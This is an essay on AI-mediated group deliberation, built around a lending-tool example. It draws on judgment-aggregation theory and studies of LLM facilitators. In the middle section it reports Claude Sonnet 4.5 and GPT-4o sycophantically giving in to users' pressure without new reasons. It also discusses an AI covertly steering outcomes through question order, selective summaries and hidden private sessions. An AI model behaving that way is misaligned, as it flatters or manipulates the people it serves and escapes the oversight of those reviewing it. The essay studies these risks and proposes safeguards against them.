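The order also affects what the teachers have reason to tell the AI. When the group decides p and q first, as in the earlier example, Ben can get the tool approved by pretending to reject p, but the bank then adopts Chloe's cut-offs. Chloe could pretend to reject q, which would leave the bank with Ben's cut-offs. If both pretend, p and q get one vote each, u passes, and the bank may use the tool without meeting either requirement, even though all three teachers believe it must meet at least one.

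Secret voting wouldn't prevent this. If Ben cares only about u, rejecting p can't hurt him however the others vote, because accepting p can only count against u. *Strategy-proof judgment aggregation* (Dietrich and List, 2005) describes the same incentive in a university committee that votes separately on a candidate's teaching and research, and grants tenure if both pass. A member who thinks the research is good but the teaching is poor, and who cares only about refusing tenure, does best to vote against both.

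They prove that a rule gives nobody this opportunity exactly when it meets two conditions. The group's verdict on a proposition must depend only on what people say about that proposition, and extra support must never turn acceptance into rejection. A premise-based rule fails the first condition, because its verdict on the conclusion depends on votes on the premises.

In the lending case, a rule that requires two votes for p, two for q and three for u meets both conditions. Ben can't help u by lying about p, because only votes on u decide u. The teachers can no longer tilt the result by lying, but whoever sets the quotas still decides whose view wins. For agendas whose propositions are more closely connected, Dietrich and List prove that only a dictatorship resists misreporting if the rule must also decide every proposition, keep those decisions consistent and allow each open question to go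 either way.

Voting on reasons may also achieve less than it seems to. Dietrich and List find that if people care only about the conclusion and vote strategically, voting on the premises leads to the same judgement as voting directly on the conclusion. Similarly, when Ben and Chloe both misreport, u passes, as it would have in a direct vote.

A discussion of a whole web of propositions can't meet the first condition, because what Ben says about p is supposed to influence what the others conclude about u. List adds that judging each proposition separately would also stop whoever sets the agenda from changing one verdict by adding or removing other questions, but it would rule out this kind of discussion.

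Running the votes in every order would not expose Ben's lie. List proves that under majority voting, nobody gains by misreporting if every order leads to the same outcome, so the AI could treat a change in the outcome between orders as a warning. But the AI would have only the reported votes, and once Ben has lied, the majorities reject p and accept q and u, which is consistent in any order. A long interview is a better safeguard, because Ben would have to invent an objection to p and keep applying it to new applicants.

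### What language models do to a discussion

A human chairperson could also exploit the order of questions, but language models add other problems. Parisi, Thain and colleagues (2026), in *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation*, asked 675 people in groups of three how to divide real money between charities. In each round, people privately proposed a split, discussed it by text for five minutes, and then proposed one again. Each group had one round without a facilitator, one in which a language model summarised the discussion, and one in which a model intervened when it detected problems such as premature agreement.

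The models made no significant difference to how closely people agreed, but they affected where the money went. One charity, the Global Fund for Women, received 5.5 percentage points less with the problem-spotting model than with no facilitator, and 3.8 points less with the summarising one. The transcripts suggest this was partly because the models repeated unusual proposals and made them look more official. For example, if Ben mentioned a cut-off in passing and the AI put it in a summary, Ana and Chloe might start bargaining around that number.

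Parisi and colleagues hadn't planned this analysis, and with nine charities they had many chances to find a shift, so another study should check the result. They also found that people preferred having a facilitator, often because it made everyone feel heard, although it didn't make speaking turns more equal. The teachers' satisfaction would therefore be poor evidence that the AI had been neutral.

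Facilitation doesn't always change the decision. *Bringing Everyone to the Table* (Alsobay, 2025) asked 281 groups to choose the best city for a sporting event, with the relevant information spread among each group's members. As a facilitator, OpenAI's GPT-4o got the least engaged members to participate more, and groups shared more information, but neither it nor a human facilitator significantly affected the final choice. That task had a best answer. A facilitator may have more influence when people must weigh values, as they do when dividing money between charities or choosing between p and q.

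An AI can also tilt the outcome by choosing what to report. *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) points out that the operators of the Habermas Machine could instruct it to highlight disagreement instead of writing a consensus statement. The AI could use the same records to send the bank's board a page about the teachers' shared support for appeals or a page about their dispute over p and q. Both pages could be accurate, but they would probably lead to different meetings.

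Enríquez, Pei and Pentland (2026) argue in *Position* that AI should facilitate democratic deliberation at scale. They prefer systems that find agreement among statements people have already made over systems that write the consensus themselves. This limits what the AI can add, but the AI still chooses which of the teachers' statements the others see.

### Agreeing with whoever is speaking

In a private session, the AI may tell the teacher what they want to hear. *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair* reports a test of Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o, both now more than a year old. A user asked for advice while making a value claim, then expressed displeasure or insisted on the claim without any new argument. Claude shifted its position towards the user's in 73% of 198 conversations, and GPT-4o did so in 81% of 100. Independent coders judged that only 18% of Claude's revisions and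 11% of GPT-4o's were based on reasons. Both models did worst on interpersonal and professional questions, where there were fewer facts to rely on.

The researchers wrote the conversations as a stress test, and the coders counted ambiguous revisions as giving in, so the models may do better in ordinary use. The result is still worrying for the per-person procedure. If the AI drops its objections whenever a teacher is annoyed, Ana, Ben and Chloe will each leave with the view they brought. Someone who reads all three records will think the AI represented a range of views, when in fact it gave in to each teacher.

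The teachers might not notice that the AI is tilting the outcome. Enríquez and colleagues describe experiments in which chatbots that validated people's opinions made those opinions more extreme and more certain. People thought the validating chatbots were unbiased and the disagreeing ones were biased, though the two were equally biased in opposite directions.

An AI that does push back may be too persuasive. Enríquez and colleagues cite evidence that messages written by language models shift policy attitudes as much as messages written by people. They also describe a gentler approach, in which an AI asks people to spell out the arguments for their position but supplies no information. In an experiment by Enríquez, this reduced extreme positions, apparently because people considered other perspectives and not because their arguments improved. But questions alone won't bring Chloe to a wide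 reflective equilibrium, because she also has to hear the formula and the best case for p. The AI has to decide how forcefully to present them.

### Summaries and simulated teachers

With a large public, the AI would have to summarise what people said. For *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?*, Zhu and colleagues (2025) collected 3,000 opinions from Americans on ten questions and had 18 language models summarise them. They trained a separate model on people's ratings to score, from 0 to 1, how well a summary represented each opinion. Unusual opinions scored 0.036 lower than the others on average, compared with a gap of 0.001 between randomly chosen groups. When people themselves reported whether they held a minority view, the gap reached 0.08 on a question about tariffs.

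These gaps are fairly small, but all 18 models under-represented unusual opinions. Some of those opinions combined a common conclusion with a rare reason. Ben's defence of p is an example, because it depends on officers seeing only "approved" or "declined". A summary could correctly report that he accepts p but omit the condition under which he would stop accepting it.

In a test in the same study's appendix, an opinion's place in the list of comments made no consistent difference to two models' summaries of up to 1,000 comments. The study's introduction nevertheless lists order bias as a finding, and Enríquez and colleagues cite the study as evidence that summaries depend on the order of the comments. Order may matter more to human readers. Enríquez and colleagues mention a study in which people felt better represented when the comments they read moved gradually from views like their own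 to different ones.

The AI could also save the teachers' time by predicting their reactions. The Habermas Machine does this when it estimates how participants would rank its drafts, a step that *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* describes as a simulated election. Zhu and colleagues' data suggest that such predictions can be quite inaccurate. They gave language models a person's written opinion and a summary, then compared the models' ratings of the summary with the person's. The best general-purpose model had an average rank correlation of only about 0.20 with people's ratings, while the specially trained model reached about 0.48.

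Weak predictions also tend to make people look more alike than they are. A model that minimises its average squared error will stay close to the typical answer when it is unsure. If such a model is well calibrated and its predictions correlate at 0.5 with people's real answers, the predictions will have only half the standard deviation of the real answers. Simulated versions of Ana, Ben and Chloe would then seem closer to agreement than the real teachers are, even if the model favoured none of them. This is a statistical argument, not a measurement of how models simulate people with worked-out moral views. The AI could check for this effect by comparing its predictions with the teachers' real answers on a few cases before relying on predictions for others.

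### Private sessions and shared conversations

In private sessions, the AI can ask Ana and Ben questions in a different order, or give Ana a weaker version of the argument against her view, and neither can see the other's session to compare. In a shared conversation, everyone sees the same words, so if the AI told Ana that p was essential and Ben that it was optional, one of them would probably ask about it.

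However, a mistake in a shared conversation reaches everyone at once. Suppose the AI has a 10% chance of wrongly talking a teacher into a particular verdict. If three teachers have independent private sessions, there is a 2.8% chance that it does this to at least two of them and so creates a majority. In a shared session, one bad argument might persuade all three, so the chance could be close to 10%. Private sessions lose much of this advantage if the same model runs all of them.

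Deliberate steering is therefore a greater risk in the per-person procedure, where it is easier to hide, while the joint procedure is more exposed to a single bad summary. Seeing the AI's messages helps only if people recognise the problem. Participants in Parisi and colleagues' groups could read everything their facilitator wrote, and most still preferred having a facilitator.

### Limiting the AI's influence

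**Randomizing the order** stops the bank from choosing it, but in the lending case it gives each teacher's view a one in three chance of winning. The AI would give the board more information by running the recorded votes in all six orders and reporting any change in the outcome. It can't do the same with a conversation, because Chloe can't forget what she heard first. With hundreds of teachers, it could give randomly chosen groups different orders and measure the effect, but with only three it would learn very little.

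**Published records.** *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* recommends that teachers be able to contest how the AI represents them. For that, the record should include the order of questions and the drafts the AI discarded. But publishing private sessions would make teachers less candid, because they would have an audience again. An independent auditor could read the sessions instead. The auditor could also send the AI one of Ana's objections under Ben's name to see whether it answers differently.

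The record should also show which words came from an AI. *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups* (2026) found that people tended to resist expressions they thought an AI had produced, and that this affected which expressions the group adopted. Resistance was weaker in groups that converged strongly on more abstract, less informative wording. The paper concludes that hiding an agent's identity suppresses a protective tendency. Its agents weren't mediators, so people might respond differently to an AI that openly runs the discussion.

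Using several different models as mediators can expose the quirks of any one of them. In a smaller experiment by Parisi and colleagues, for instance, groups facilitated by Google's Gemini gave relatively more to an animal welfare charity than groups without a facilitator. But using several models won't correct a bias they share, such as the under-representation of unusual opinions in Zhu and colleagues' study.

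**The right to reject the final statement** lets Ben refuse a summary that leaves out his condition, but the AI still chooses which statement the teachers vote on. Their rankings of the options form a cycle. If the AI proposed the q cut-offs, a majority would back them over no tool, and the vote wouldn't show that a majority prefers the p cut-offs to the q cut-offs. The teachers therefore also need the right to propose alternatives. Enríquez and colleagues similarly recommend offering several options, because a single recommendation can anchor people's judgement. Even then, a majority will prefer some alternative to any statement the AI puts forward, so the AI should give the board the result of every pairwise vote.
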